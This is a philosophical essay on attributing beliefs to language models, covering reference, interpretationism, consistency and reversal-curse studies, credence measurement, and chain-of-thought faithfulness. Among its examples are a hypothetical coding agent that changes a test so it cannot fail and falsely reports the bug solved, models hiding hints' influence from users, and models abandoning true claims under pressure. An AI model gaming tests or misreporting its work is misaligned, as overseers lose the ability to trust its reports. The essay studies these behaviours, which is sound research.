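Frankish (2024), in *What are large language models doing*, asks whether models really converse with us or only produce text that looks like conversation. He bases his answer on whether they have reasons for what they say, rather than on whether they understand it, because understanding is hard to measure. He says that he "sort of" understands a sentence about elm, ash and beech trees, for example, though he couldn't identify them. People ask a question because they want to know something and believe that the hearer may know it, and they have reasons for answering too. On this approach, a model answers us only if it replies because of its beliefs and desires.

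Inferring a model's beliefs from its assertions seems circular, because we need to know something about its beliefs to tell whether it asserts anything. This would not trouble Davidson and Lewis, who never expected to settle one before the other. For them, an interpreter tries out a whole set of beliefs, desires and meanings and sees how well it fits the evidence.

In *The outputs of LLMs are meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue that language models lack the intentions needed to give their words meaning. When a sentence could express several things, as "the bank is closed" can, the speaker's intention decides which one it expresses. They extend this to all language, arguing that every expression has many possible interpretations. They then argue that a model trained only on text has no information about the things words refer to, so it can't intend to refer to them. If they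 are right, "the meeting is on Tuesday" reveals no belief about a meeting when a model writes it, because the sentence has no meaning.

In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever (2025) defend the opposite extreme, that ChatGPT is a complete linguistic and cognitive agent. They start from observations of what it does and infer the rest from assumptions about how mental states depend on one another. On an intermediate view, a model's words have meaning whether or not the model asserts anything.

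### Borrowed meaning and invented names

Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, imagine a picnic where ants happen to trace the pattern "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete" in the sand, just as a text message with the same words arrives from Luke, who is taking a logic class. The ants have said nothing, but Luke has said something false about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, since Kurt Gödel proved the result. This holds even if Luke learned the name from a single mistaken sentence and knows nothing else about Peano.

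Externalists about meaning explain the difference by facts outside Luke's head. Luke, unlike the ants, belongs to a community whose use of "Peano" traces back to Peano. Speakers also defer to experts, so people who can't tell elms from beeches still refer to elms when they say "elm". On this view, the walker was probably just wrong about the tree. The view also implies that Luke has a false belief about Peano. An interpreter who always chose the content that made Luke right would instead credit him with a true belief about Gödel, the only person who fits his description.

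A model might have learned the name from the same sentence as Luke. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that its lack of contact with the world is then no more of an obstacle to reference than Luke's ignorance, because the history of the words it learned from already connects them to things. Reference then depends on whether the model belongs to the community of speakers. Membership might require drawing the usual inferences from a word, but these are connections between words, which models are best placed to learn. It might also require an intention, at least an implicit one, to use words as the community does. Young children seem to meet this condition without being able to explain it, and Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether models do.

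Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that a case like Luke's shows only that someone can refer to Peano while knowing nothing about him. Luke still intends to refer to Peano, so his case doesn't show that reference is possible without intentions.

Even if a model's words refer and its sentences are new, we can't infer that it has beliefs. A photocopied page of a biography still refers to Shakespeare, though the copier believes nothing about him. Lederman and Mahowald argue that sentences nobody has written before can also have borrowed meaning. They describe a program that replaces each name in a sentence with another name drawn at random from its data. Given "Shakespeare was born in 1564", it might produce "Plato was born in 1564", which is false but meaningful, because the program reliably keeps the grammatical structure of the original. Modern models preserve intelligibility, which is more demanding.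 If they learn from text that people can understand, they produce text that people can understand, and if they learned from gibberish they would produce gibberish.

Lederman and Mahowald then raise a problem for this account. They asked ChatGPT (GPT-4) to choose a real historical figure, invent a new name for that person and describe them. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who played a critical role in the French Revolution, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety and died in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, but if no earlier text uses it for him, its reference can't come from the training data.

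Lederman and Mahowald consider other ways in which people might have supplied the reference of names that a model invents. Human feedback during training doesn't explain it, because they expect that models without such feedback could do the task well enough. The developers' intentions don't either, since a team might build the same model only to measure how probable sentences are. Nor do the user's intentions, since the name would still seem to refer if a computer had generated the prompt by chance. The most promising option is that readers supply the meaning, but then a frog that croaked only before rain, with a sound like "rain", would apparently be using an English word. On a standard theory, introducing a name requires an intention to use it for a particular thing. Models that have intentions could do this in the usual way, so Lederman and Mahowald take invented names as some evidence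 that models have beliefs, desires and intentions. They also have some sympathy for the view that the invented names don't refer to anyone.

The example is weaker evidence of which man the model was describing. Louis de Saint-Just also sat on the Committee and went to the guillotine with Robespierre, so much of the description fits him too. If we asked the model who Marion Starlight was, it would give a name. But that name would be a new choice unless the model's internal state already picked out one man when it wrote the description.

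### Which liquid a model means by "water"

Externalism helps to fix what a model's words are about, but it also means that we can't work this out from the model's behaviour and internals alone. The standard example is Hilary Putnam's Twin Earth, a planet just like ours except that the clear liquid in its rivers and oceans has a different chemical composition, XYZ. When people there say "water", they refer to XYZ, even if nobody on either planet knows any chemistry. Chalmers notes that the same seems to be true of beliefs, since someone on Earth believes that there is water in the ocean and a perfect duplicate on Twin Earth does not.

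Two language models could have identical weights even though one was trained on text from Earth and the other on text from Twin Earth, where the liquid called "water" is XYZ instead of H₂O. They would give the same answers and compute the same activations, but one would have beliefs about H₂O and the other about XYZ. In *Making AI Intelligible* (2021), Cappelen and Dever call it "wrong-headed through and through" to look in a system's internal computation for what a term is about.

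Chalmers replies that an interpreter can take facts about the surroundings into account or settle for narrow content, the part of a belief's content that depends only on the system's internal state. The two models share this narrow content. He adds that where the surroundings are unclear, an interpreter can use a description such as "the clear liquid around here" instead of "water" without losing much of the explanation.

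Narrow content explains what a system does. Suppose two companies use the same assistant, and both copies read the same message and write "the main server is down". The narrow content of their beliefs explains why both copies advise staff to save their work. But one company's server may be down while the other's is running, so narrow content alone doesn't determine which belief is true. We also need to know which company each copy works for, which is easy to check. We also know that models learn from text written on Earth. The externalist problem is therefore a reason to look at facts outside the model, and those facts are usually available.

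Attributing a belief is harder when the model has learned a word from communities that use it differently, as with "football" in British and American text. Mandelkern and Linzen accept that models may belong to many speech communities at once, and that this may leave some of their words without a definite reference. They add that the same is plausibly true of people, on a smaller scale.

Text itself is a more relevant rival content for language models than XYZ. A model that learned by predicting words might have beliefs mainly about words, so that "water boils at 100 degrees" would express a belief about what people write. Chalmers calls this question tricky, but thinks that models can at least represent the structure of the world beyond language. Beliefs about the world and beliefs about what people write differ where people often write something false. If a model predicts that many people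 will say we use only ten per cent of our brains, and also says that this is a myth, it is not treating what people write as the truth. It might still be tracking what experts write. Researchers face the same difficulty with chimpanzees, who might represent what another animal sees or only where its eyes point.

### Beliefs as part of the best explanation

Interpretationists don't need to settle what a model's words mean before they ask what it believes. According to Lederman and Mahowald, a good explanation of a system's behaviour in terms of beliefs and desires has to predict accurately, cover a wide range of circumstances and be easy to use. Saying that an apple falls because it wants to reach the ground is easy but useless, because we have no independent way to tell when the apple has this desire. An account of a model's answers in terms of its weights might be perfectly accurate, but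 nobody could use it to predict what the model will say about Lu. We can predict much of this easily by supposing that the model thinks Lu is a French history professor. Some wrong or inconsistent answers wouldn't rule out this explanation, but if the model constantly contradicted itself about Lu, we would have to stop crediting it with beliefs about Lu.

Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman defend an interpretationist account of language models. Goldstein denies that beliefs attributed this way are merely "as if" beliefs, since geologists infer tectonic plates from their effects and that does not make the plates "as if" objects. On Goldstein and Lederman's view, each conversation with a model is a separate agent with its own beliefs.

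DeVita (2026), in *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?*, objects that interpretationism attributes too much. DeVita thinks that saying a robot vacuum cleaner wants to clean the flat could also explain its behaviour, but would describe nothing real. Chalmers has proposed attributing "quasi-beliefs", which play some of the roles of beliefs in explaining behaviour and leave open whether the system has a mind. DeVita finds the resulting explanations hollow. This dispute is about what kind of state we are attributing, and it doesn't settle the content of that state. If an assistant has only quasi-beliefs, we still have to find out whether it quasi-believes that the files are safe or only that the backup command ran.

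### How models differ from animals

We can explain why a dog digs by saying that it wants a bone and believes there is one under the soil. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, describe beliefs, desires and actions as a triad in which knowing any two lets us make a reasonable guess at the third. They identify several ways this kind of inference works less well for language models than for animals.

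A model's beliefs depend far more on context than an animal's do. A dog won't believe that it is a different dog because someone tells it so, but a model may keep answering as a different model after its instructions say it is one. It is hard to tell from the outside whether the instructions changed the model's beliefs or led it to play a part. So if a model affirms something in one conversation and denies it in another, we can't conclude that it was insincere in either.

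Goldstein and Lederman treat each conversation as a separate agent, so there is nothing odd about two conversations disagreeing. But this also weakens the evidence, because an answer from a fresh conversation is evidence about the first agent's beliefs only to the extent that the two agents are alike. They probably are alike on facts that both learned in training, but not on a user's meeting if only one of them has seen the calendar.

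We also know much less about models' motives than about animals'. Smith and colleagues say that feeding, fleeing, fighting and mating are reasonable guesses at an animal's motives in most situations. Clayton and Dickinson could assume that their jays wanted fresh worms, and without that assumption their result would have meant little. The obvious candidate for a model's motive is reducing its training error, but Smith and colleagues compare this to saying that animals aim to spread their genes, something animals don't think about.

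Asking models about their goals may not reveal them. *Do LLMs Have Desires?* reports that models state consistent preferences when they choose between pairs of outcomes, such as how many lives to save. The researchers then gave models a chance to bring about their preferred outcomes by doing better work. This did not change the quality of their work, although it did change when the prompt urged them to try harder, gave them a role to play or suggested that the task was harmful. An interpreter who relied on the stated preferences would have predicted the wrong behaviour. A mistake about a model's goals can also lead to a mistake about its beliefs. An assistant that wants to keep its user informed writes "I have backed up your files" when it believes that it has, but one that only wants the user to be satisfied might write the same sentence while believing that the backup had failed.

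Finally, a model in an ordinary conversation can only write. The best evidence that people are lying is that they act against what they said, as when a man says there is no beer and then goes to the refrigerator to fetch one. Smith and colleagues point out that it is easy to catch a model contradicting itself, but both statements are text, and it isn't obvious which should count as showing its true belief.

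### How far agents that use tools restore the difference

A model working as an agent writes commands that other software carries out, for example to search a folder, change a program or send a payment. Smith and colleagues suggest that such agents give us more evidence, because their actions can conflict with what they say. A command is still text that the same network produces in the same way. But if an agent writes that a file is in one folder and then opens another to get it, opening that folder has consequences for its task that the written claim did not.

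Suppose a coding agent asked to fix a bug leaves it in place, changes the test so it can't fail, and reports that the problem is solved. The edit suggests that the agent believed the bug was still there, contrary to what it wrote. But Smith and colleagues warn that behaviour in realistic settings can be at least as hard to interpret as behaviour in artificial ones, because it has more possible explanations. Training may have rewarded changes that make tests pass, so that the agent now makes them without any belief about the bug, much as a plover performs its broken-wing display. To tell these explanations apart, we could give the agent another task that the bug would affect, such as processing data that the bug would corrupt. An agent that worked around the bug there would be using the same information for a different purpose, which Starzak and Newen require of a belief.

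An agent's tool use also can't distinguish between two beliefs unless they call for different commands. An agent that believes its backup command ran, but has no view on whether the copies are sound, has more reason to check them before deleting the originals than an agent that believes the files are safe. If the agent deletes the originals straight away, it may have believed the files were safe, or it may not have cared. Tool use restores much of the distinction between saying and doing, but it doesn't show what the agent wants.

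### The lost keycard

Smith and colleagues doubt that the evidence will always single out one belief, even for a person whose goals we know. They imagine someone who arrives at the office without a keycard and says "I left it at home." This person's belief could in principle be described as the belief that the card is on the bed, somewhere in the bedroom, in the cupboard, on a flat surface or in a coat pocket, and they suggest that there may be no deeper truth about which description is right.

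That depends on how the story continues. If the speaker, when asked, remembers hanging up a coat with the card in its pocket, they had a more specific belief all along, but we couldn't tell what it was from the remark alone. If they only noticed an empty pocket and reasoned that the card must be at home, they have no belief about the bed or the cupboard. Their belief is then unspecific but not indeterminate, and "that the card is at home" is the correct attribution.

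Indeterminacy requires two attributions that no fact decides between. Suppose the card turns up in the shared hallway of the speaker's building. Whether the speaker's belief was true depends on whether the hallway counts as home. The speaker may never have settled that, and nothing in their memory or habits may settle it either. If so, no fact decides between "it is in my flat" and "it is in my building". Such cases exist, but there are far fewer of them than the original list of rooms and pockets suggests.

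These possibilities are harder to tell apart in a model, because a follow-up question can produce a belief that wasn't there before. If a model writes that it left a keycard at home and we ask where, it will name a place. But with a model, unlike a person, we can return to the moment before the question and ask it again many times. If the model gives different answers, such as the bed, the cupboard and the coat, it probably had no belief about the exact place. Getting the same answer every time is weaker evidence that it had one, because "in my coat pocket" may just be a likely thing for anyone to write.

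### Whether a model has a single correct list of beliefs

Chalmers hopes that researchers will one day be able to keep a running log of an AI system's beliefs, goals and other attitudes. Marcus Ashby questioned this in a poster, *Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?*, at the 2026 meeting of the European Society for Philosophy and Psychology in Utrecht. Ashby argues that if a system's beliefs are whatever best makes sense of its behaviour and internal organisation, then several incompatible sets of beliefs and desires may fit equally well. There would then be no unique list to record, and the log's contents would depend on the interpreter's choices. Ashby concludes that we must either give up this view of belief, known as interpretationism, or find constraints strict enough to rule out all but one set.

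The argument starts from the claim that the evidence fits more than one interpretation and concludes that there may be no fact about which one is correct. Interpretationists have to accept that step if the claim holds for all possible evidence, but representationalists don't. Chalmers's project doesn't depend on interpretationism. He agrees that theories that base a state's content on how a system uses it often leave some indeterminacy, and notes that many philosophers now combine use with the information the state carries about the world.

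The objection is also less serious for interpretationists than it appears. Davidson compared choosing between equally good interpretations to choosing between Fahrenheit and Celsius, which give different numbers for the same temperature. If every acceptable interpretation of an assistant includes the belief that the backup failed, an interpretationist can treat that belief as a fact about the assistant, however much the interpretations differ elsewhere.

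The comparison with thermometers doesn't cover interpretations that conflict. Ashby's abstract gives no example from an actual agent, but the uncertainty about goals makes it easy to construct one. Suppose an assistant lets a user delete the original files without a warning. It may want to protect the user's work and believe that the backup succeeded, or it may want the work to disappear and believe that the backup failed. Both interpretations predict its silence, but they attribute opposite beliefs to it. We could separate them by telling the assistant that the backup had failed and giving it a chance to make another, because only an assistant that wanted to protect the work would have a reason to do so. Until someone runs such a test, the assistant's belief is underdetermined, and we have no reason to call it indeterminate.

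## Evidence from what models say when asked

Suppose that on a Tuesday someone asks a model about the local library, and it writes "the library closes at six". The model may believe that the library closes at six today, that it closes at six every day, or only that the library's website gives six as the closing time. Any of these beliefs could produce the sentence, but they imply different answers to follow-up questions.

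| Contents to separate | Question | What the answer would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Six today, or six every day | "When does it close on Saturday?" | "Six" fits the belief about every day. "I don't know" fits the belief about today. |
| Six today, or six on the website | "It shut at noon today for repairs, and nobody changed the website. Were you wrong about today?" | "Yes" fits the belief about today. "No, I only knew what the website said" fits the belief about the website. |
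| Six every day, or six on the website | "A notice on the door says it closes at four on Sundays. Can both you and the notice be right?" | "No" fits the belief about every day. "Yes, the website may be out of date" fits the belief about the website. |

The answers to these questions can be misleading. An agreeable assistant may apologise for being wrong about today regardless of what it believed, and a model with no view about Saturdays may invent one when asked, just as it might invent a place for the lost keycard. It helps to ask each question in many fresh copies of the conversation and to word it in more than one way.

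Suppose a model says that a library closes at six. Rewording the question shows whether the answer depends on the question's content or on particular words. Asking about consequences, such as whether someone could return a book at half past six, shows whether the model uses the information. Asking whether six is when the doors lock or when the desk stops lending can show that the model's belief was less specific than its sentence. Researchers can also translate the question, or challenge the answer and see which claims the model retracts.

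### Rewording and consequences

*Do Language Models Have Beliefs?* reported early tests of this kind in 2021, on models with about 100 million parameters, which is small by today's standards. The researchers asked for the same fact in two wordings, such as "Player Ali Kanaan plays for what team?" and "What team is Ali Kanaan associated with?" The models gave the same answer to both wordings 69.5 percent of the time on one set of questions and only 25.8 percent on another. They were much more consistent when their first answer was correct. On the first set, their answers matched 92 percent of the time when the first was correct and 61 percent when it was wrong.

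The researchers also tested whether the models' answers were consistent with each other. A model that accepts "a viper is a vertebrate" should accept "a viper has a brain", and the models got such consequences right 85.6 percent of the time. By the same rule, a model that denies that vipers have brains should deny that they are vertebrates, but the models did this only 16.5 percent of the time. They seem to have learned to label each sentence largely independently of the others.

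A model can give mismatched answers in such a test without contradicting itself. A retired player may be associated with a club without playing for it, so a model could give two different answers to the questions about Ali Kanaan and be right both times. The test depends on the two wordings having the same meaning, and anyone attributing a fine-grained belief has to check that they do.

Newer models handle rewording far better. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They asked about each fact in wording close to the original article and again in more natural wording, and collected eight answers to every question. They found no significant effect of phrasing in 104 statistical comparisons. But the comparisons measured performance over the whole set of questions, so a model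 could still have answered some individual facts correctly in one wording and not in the other. Each fact also had a single agreed answer, so the result is little evidence of how stable models are on disputed questions.

### The reversal curse

Some rewordings change the order of the two halves of a fact. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, found that a model could then fail to give the fact. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts about fictitious celebrities, such as that the composer of *Abyssal Melodies* is Uriah Hawthorne, using thirty paraphrases of each. The paraphrases always put the description before the name for some facts and the name first for others.

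When the training data gave the description before the name, the model could supply the name from the description 96.7 percent of the time, but the description from the name 0.1 percent of the time. When the data gave the name first, the model scored 50 percent in the same order and zero in reverse. In these reversed tests, it gave the correct name no higher a probability than a random one.

Berglund and colleagues found a similar pattern for real people. GPT-4 could name a well-known celebrity's parent 79 percent of the time, but could name the celebrity from the parent's name only 33 percent of the time. For example, it could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but couldn't name him as her son. This was weaker evidence than the experiment with invented facts, because nobody outside OpenAI knew what text GPT-4 was trained on or in which order.

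When the prompt contained "A is B", GPT-4 easily inferred "B is A", so the models' failure did not come from an inability to reverse the relation. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) reaches the same conclusion from controlled experiments, which traced the failure to word order in training rather than difficulty understanding inverse relations. Models trained on both orders were almost equally accurate in each.

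A fair test also requires that the reversed statement follow from the original. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that swapping A and B in "A is B" does not always produce such a statement. For example, "Venus is a planet" does not entail that any given planet is Venus, so a model would be right not to infer it.

The reversal curse has weakened in large models but persists. When GPT-5 had to answer without reasoning first in the tests by Calderon and colleagues, it answered 82.9 percent of questions in the order of the source article and 74 percent in reverse. These figures cover only facts that the model could reproduce when given the article up to the point where the answer appears. Letting GPT-5 reason before answering shrank the gap from 9 points to 2. However, the facts come from Wikipedia, and the models' training data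 may have contained many of them in both orders. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran a stricter test in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, training a model with a billion parameters on facts in one order only. The model still scored close to zero in reverse, though a change to the training data raised this to 50 percent.

On most views of content, "Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of *Abyssal Melodies*" and "the composer of *Abyssal Melodies* is Uriah Hawthorne" express a single belief. They are true in the same possible worlds and involve the same concepts. So it is hard to describe a model that shows the reversal curse as believing one and not the other. Calderon and colleagues argue that the model has stored the fact but can't always retrieve it, like a person with a name on the tip of their tongue. Their main evidence is that models did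 no worse on reverse questions than on direct ones when the questions were multiple choice, and nine of the 13 did better on the reverse questions.

That is good evidence that something links the two names, but the link may be less specific than the fact. One of their examples is that Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club. A model that had stored only that Oasis and the Boardwalk are somehow connected could pick Oasis from a list of four bands. Before crediting it with the belief about the first gig, we would also want to ask it whether Oasis played their first or last gig there.

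### Asking in another language

Translation changes the words of a question while leaving its content roughly the same. In *SWORD*, Park, Kang and colleagues (2026) took 500 facts from the database Wikidata and made four false versions of each by swapping one item for another. They put all of these into eight languages and asked five models, most of them small, to judge each sentence true or false.

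Llama 3.1 8B accepted 88 percent of the true statements in Korean and 85 percent in German. But when Park and colleagues made the statements false by swapping in a related but wrong item, it rejected 58 percent of them in German and only 30 percent in Korean. Gemini 2.5 Flash showed no such gap, but it had also written the sentences, which may have helped it.

Llama called most Korean sentences true, whether they were or not, so a "true" answer gave little information about any particular sentence. It would therefore be a mistake to infer from these answers that Llama has hundreds of false beliefs in Korean. A researcher who had shown it only the true statements would have concluded that it knew nearly all of them.

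A different problem appears with facts that are probably in a model's training data in only one or a few languages, such as the details of a Serbian monastery. Bandarkar, Ansell and Cohn (2026), in *Large Reasoning Models Struggle to Transfer Parametric Knowledge Across Scripts*, tested five reasoning models on such facts. The models were 12 to 13 percentage points more likely to answer correctly when the question used the same script as the language the fact came from, after adjusting for their reading comprehension in each language. Whether the two languages belonged to the same family made no significant difference.

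The model fails partly because it doesn't identify what the question is about. When Bandarkar and colleagues inserted the key name, in its original script, at the start of the model's reasoning, accuracy rose by about 2 points on questions that crossed scripts and by half a point on the others. For one model, Qwen3-235B, the gap between the two kinds of question fell from about 7 points to 4.

This is similar to Anna's situation with the two names for Venus. A model may have a belief about a monastery under its Cyrillic name and none under the Latin spelling. "The model believes that the monastery has a blue dome" would then be misleading, because it leaves out which name the belief depends on. However, supplying the name helped only slightly, so unrecognised names can explain only part of the gap.

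A model's answers to even ordinary factual questions can change from one language to another. *Inference-Time Steering for Cross-Lingual Factual Consistency in LLMs* (2026) reports that free-form answers sampled repeatedly from four models, including Llama 4 Maverick, were "systematically unstable" across languages.

### Pushing back

A model that gives up an answer because the user insists on a different one may not have believed the first. This test is more revealing for beliefs that nobody should give up so easily. If a model says that the library closes at six and then agrees that it closes at five, it might still have believed its first answer, since people also change their minds about opening hours when someone contradicts them, and they are usually right to.

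Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026), in *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, tried this with five beliefs they call core, meaning that so much else depends on each one that giving it up would force wide changes elsewhere. They argue that people give such beliefs special protection. For example, someone who can't answer a clever argument that the Earth is flat normally concludes that the argument is flawed. Sokol and colleagues tested whether models would also hold on to a core belief when they ran out of replies.

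Each conversation began with a false statement: that the Earth is flat, that the Apollo landing was fake, that Barcelona is the capital of Spain, that evolution is false, or that 2 + 2 = 5. The models firmly rejected these at first. The researchers then applied four kinds of pressure, without ever offering evidence about the Earth, Spain or arithmetic. They argued that the model had no real knowledge, only patterns from its training data. They appealed to friendship and asked the model to trust them over the texts it had learned from. They used its earlier concessions against it. They also criticised how it argued, for example by telling it that it always found a graceful way to avoid committing itself.

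The study ran each conversation five times on eight models available in October 2025, including GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and then on eight successors in February 2026. A model counted as giving in if it endorsed the false statement or openly suspended judgement about the true one. It did not count as giving in if it admitted that it couldn't be certain but kept affirming the truth. This rule is sensible because it separates the belief that the Earth is round from the belief that one can prove it.

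All eight of the earlier models gave in, typically after three to eight turns, and appeals to friendship were enough to move them. The later models, which included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, often saw through those appeals. Some spotted the contradiction the researchers were steering them into and rejected the premise that led to it. But the researchers still got every later model to give in, usually by getting it to admit that its confidence was only a product of its training data and then applying that admission to the fact in question. Sokol and colleagues conclude that the models did not treat these five beliefs as core under the test conditions, but leave open whether models have other core beliefs.

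The evidence for even this limited conclusion has gaps. A model counted as failing if it failed in any of five runs, and the paper doesn't report how often models failed or how many failures were endorsements and how many were suspensions. It describes the conversations both as stopping when the model gave in and as continuing for all 20 turns, so it is unclear whether models returned to the truth afterwards. The researchers also didn't try the same pressure on people or on less central beliefs. A model might give up "the Earth is round" after six turns but its belief about the library's hours after one, in which case the more central belief would still be better protected.

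It is also unclear whether the models' final statements expressed what they believed. One of the prompts told the model to say plainly, without caveats, that the belief was false. A model that complied may have changed its mind, followed the instruction, or played along with what it took to be a game or a test. After agreeing that the Earth is flat, GPT-4o described a sun that circles overhead like a lamp and ships that shrink into the distance without dipping below the horizon. Drawing out the consequences of a claim is normally a sign of believing it, but novelists also do this with claims they don't believe. Sokol and colleagues told the models not to answer hypothetically and excluded answers that the models marked as pretence, but they accept that a model could still have been pretending without saying so.

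### What an inconsistent answer shows

Suppose a model tells one user that the library closes at six and another that it closes at five. At least one answer is false, but that doesn't show the model has a false belief. The best evidence of a false belief is consistency. If the library closes at five, but the model answers six in every language and however the question is worded, and advises people to come at half past five, then it is wrong about the closing time.

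Inconsistent answers may instead come from partial belief. If a model answers the same question with "six" 70 times out of 100 and "five" the other 30, it may be leaning towards six without being sure. In that case, the proportions should stay roughly the same when we reword the question. If rewording shifts the answers from nearly all "six" to nearly all "five", the wording is determining the answers, not a partial belief.

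Sometimes a model's answers differ because the questions are about different things. A model that answers "six" to people who ask on weekdays and "five" to people who ask on Saturdays may have a consistent belief about the timetable. If so, our mistake was to leave the day out of the belief we attributed to it. The same may be true of the two answers about Ali Kanaan, and of answers that depend on which name for a monastery appears in the question.

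If the answers only reflect something unrelated to libraries, such as a tendency to call every sentence true, they are no evidence of a belief about the library. Llama's judgements in Korean come close to this. The model may still have such a belief, though, and a better question might reveal it. In the reversal experiments, for example, models that failed to produce an answer often recognised it in a list.

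How inconsistent something can be and still have beliefs is partly a philosophical question. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, distinguish being irrational from being arational. A person with contradictory beliefs is irrational because they fall short of a standard that applies to them, while a toaster is arational because no such standard applies to it. They argue that a model that has only been pre-trained is more like the toaster. Its internal states serve to predict text, so if people write contradictory things, predicting both is correct. On their view, these states are not beliefs because belief aims at truth. They argue that further training that rewards truthful answers can give the states that aim, and that contradictions would then be irrational.

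If this is right, the same pair of contradictory answers could show irrationality in an assistant without showing any in the raw model behind it. Not everyone will accept the premise. Schwitzgebel's conditions for belief*, for example, concern only what a model tends to output, not what its states are for.

### Whether answers reveal a degree of belief

If a model only leans towards six, we might want to know how strongly. Keeling and Street examine three ways researchers try to measure a model's credence, using the claim that David Fincher directed *Fight Club*. Researchers can ask the model how confident it is, ask the question many times and count the answers, or look up the probability the model gives to the word "Yes". Keeling and Street argue that all three may miss any credence the model has.

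Keeling and Street object to stated confidence as evidence because software picks each word of a model's output partly by chance. A model that says "75%" might have said "90%" on another run, so the number matches its credence only by luck. This objection alone shows only that a single report is unreliable. A bathroom scale that gives inconsistent readings is still useful if we weigh ourselves several times, and Keeling and Street agree that the spread of many reports could be informative in principle.

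The trouble with counting answers is that the counts depend on settings that the user chooses. One of these is temperature, T. The model first gives every possible next token k a score, xₖ, and the software turns the scores into probabilities with the formula

pₖ = exp(xₖ/T) / Σᵢ exp(xᵢ/T)

Suppose "Yes" scores 2, "No" scores 0 and no other answer has a realistic chance. The probability of "Yes" is then 88 percent at a temperature of 1, 98 percent at 0.5 and 73 percent at 2. The model is the same each time, so these can't all be its credence. Some sampling methods also discard unlikely tokens before picking one, which makes the answers look more consistent.

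Keeling and Street think it is reasonable to reply that we can use the temperature from training, usually 1, and discard nothing, so that the counts reflect the probabilities the model learned. But they still see no reason to think that those probabilities represent the model's credence. The probabilities are for the next piece of text, and a model might give "Yes" 88 percent because people write it that often after such a question.

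Another problem with reading the probabilities directly is deciding which words to count. Suppose a model is asked "Did Fincher direct *Fight Club*?" and gives "Yes" a probability of 62 percent, "Sure" 8, "No" 10 and "Probably" 12, with the remaining 8 spread over irrelevant words. Counting only "Yes" gives a credence of 62 percent, but seems arbitrary because "Sure" means the same here. Adding "Sure" gives 70 percent, but this treats the probability of irrelevant words as doubt about Fincher. If we keep only the words that agree or disagree ("Yes", "Sure" and "No"), the credence is 70 out of 80, or 87.5 percent.

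Hofweber and colleagues defend the last of these methods. They define a model's credence as the probability of agreeing divided by the probability of agreeing or disagreeing. Keeling and Street object that this leaves out "Probably", which also expresses an attitude to the claim. If we include it, there is no obvious way to combine the word's 12 percent probability with the degree of confidence it expresses. Hofweber and colleagues prefer to leave such words out. They regard "I'm quite sure that Fincher directed it" as a claim about Fincher together with a comment on the speaker's own confidence, and they want to measure that confidence separately to check whether the comment matches it.

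That seems a fair answer to the objection about "Probably", but it doesn't address rewording. Models can give different probabilities when asked "Did Fincher direct *Fight Club*?" and "Is it true that Fincher directed *Fight Club*?", and the formula provides no way to choose between them. It can also assign a model high credence in both a claim and its denial. Hofweber and colleagues accept this, and say that such a model does have credences, though irrational ones. But if a model calls nearly everything true, the formula seems to measure its habit of agreeing rather than its credences. Hofweber and colleagues also restrict their account to what they call revealed belief, because it can't work for a model that lies.

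These numbers may still be useful, and whether a model's stated probabilities predict its decisions is a separate question. But a single figure may mix several kinds of uncertainty. If a model assigns "Yes" a probability of 70 percent after "Does the library close at six?", it may be unsure of the closing time. Or it may be sure of the weekday closing time but unsure which day we mean, or sure of what the website says but unsure whether to trust it. Asking about each of these separately would tell us more than a better formula would.

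### Written reasoning as testimony

Many models now write out a chain of thought before they answer. A model might write that the website lists ten to six on weekdays, that today is Tuesday, and that the library therefore closes at six. If we could take this at face value, it would settle most of our questions about what the model believes about the library. But it is a kind of testimony, so we need to know how reliable it is.

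In the usual test, researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a particular option, for instance in data attached to the question. If the model switches to that option, the hint presumably influenced it, and the researchers check whether its written reasoning acknowledges this. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) summarises the best-known study of this kind, by Chen and colleagues (2025). Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had influenced it 25 percent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39 percent of the time.

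Young repeated the test on 12 models whose weights are public, using 498 questions and six types of hint. The hints changed an answer in 10,276 cases. In those cases, Seed-1.6-Flash acknowledged the hint least often, 39.7 percent of the time, and DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale most often, 89.9 percent. The models acknowledged hints that relied on sycophancy, the tendency to go along with an answer someone else suggests, only 53.9 percent of the time.

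These figures depend on what counts as an acknowledgement. Young reports that three methods of classifying the same cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. On sycophancy hints, some of the methods agreed barely more often than chance. The rates also depend on the kind of hint. In a study by Cornish and Rogers that Young cites, when DeepSeek-R1 solved logic puzzles, it mentioned harmful hints 94.6 percent of the time and helpful ones less than 2 percent of the time.

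Models also mention hints far more often in their reasoning than in the answers they give users. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) used a keyword search and reports rates of 87.5 percent for reasoning and 28.6 percent for answers. Young takes the gap to suggest that models recognise a hint's influence and suppress it in their answers. A more mundane explanation is that reasoning tends to go over everything in the question, while answers are short. A keyword search also doesn't distinguish "the hint says C, so I'll choose C" from "the hint says C, but let me check". The reasoning is still the better place to look for what a model believes.

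A model that leaves a hint out of its explanation may still believe its answer. People often don't know what influenced them, and someone who picks a wine because of the label may sincerely believe that it tastes better. But the hint could also change what the model believes, and leaving it out can hide that change. A model that chooses C because hidden data marks it as correct may believe that C is true, or only that C will score a point. If the model then justifies C with chemistry and never mentions the data, its explanation supports the first belief, even though it may have had only the second.

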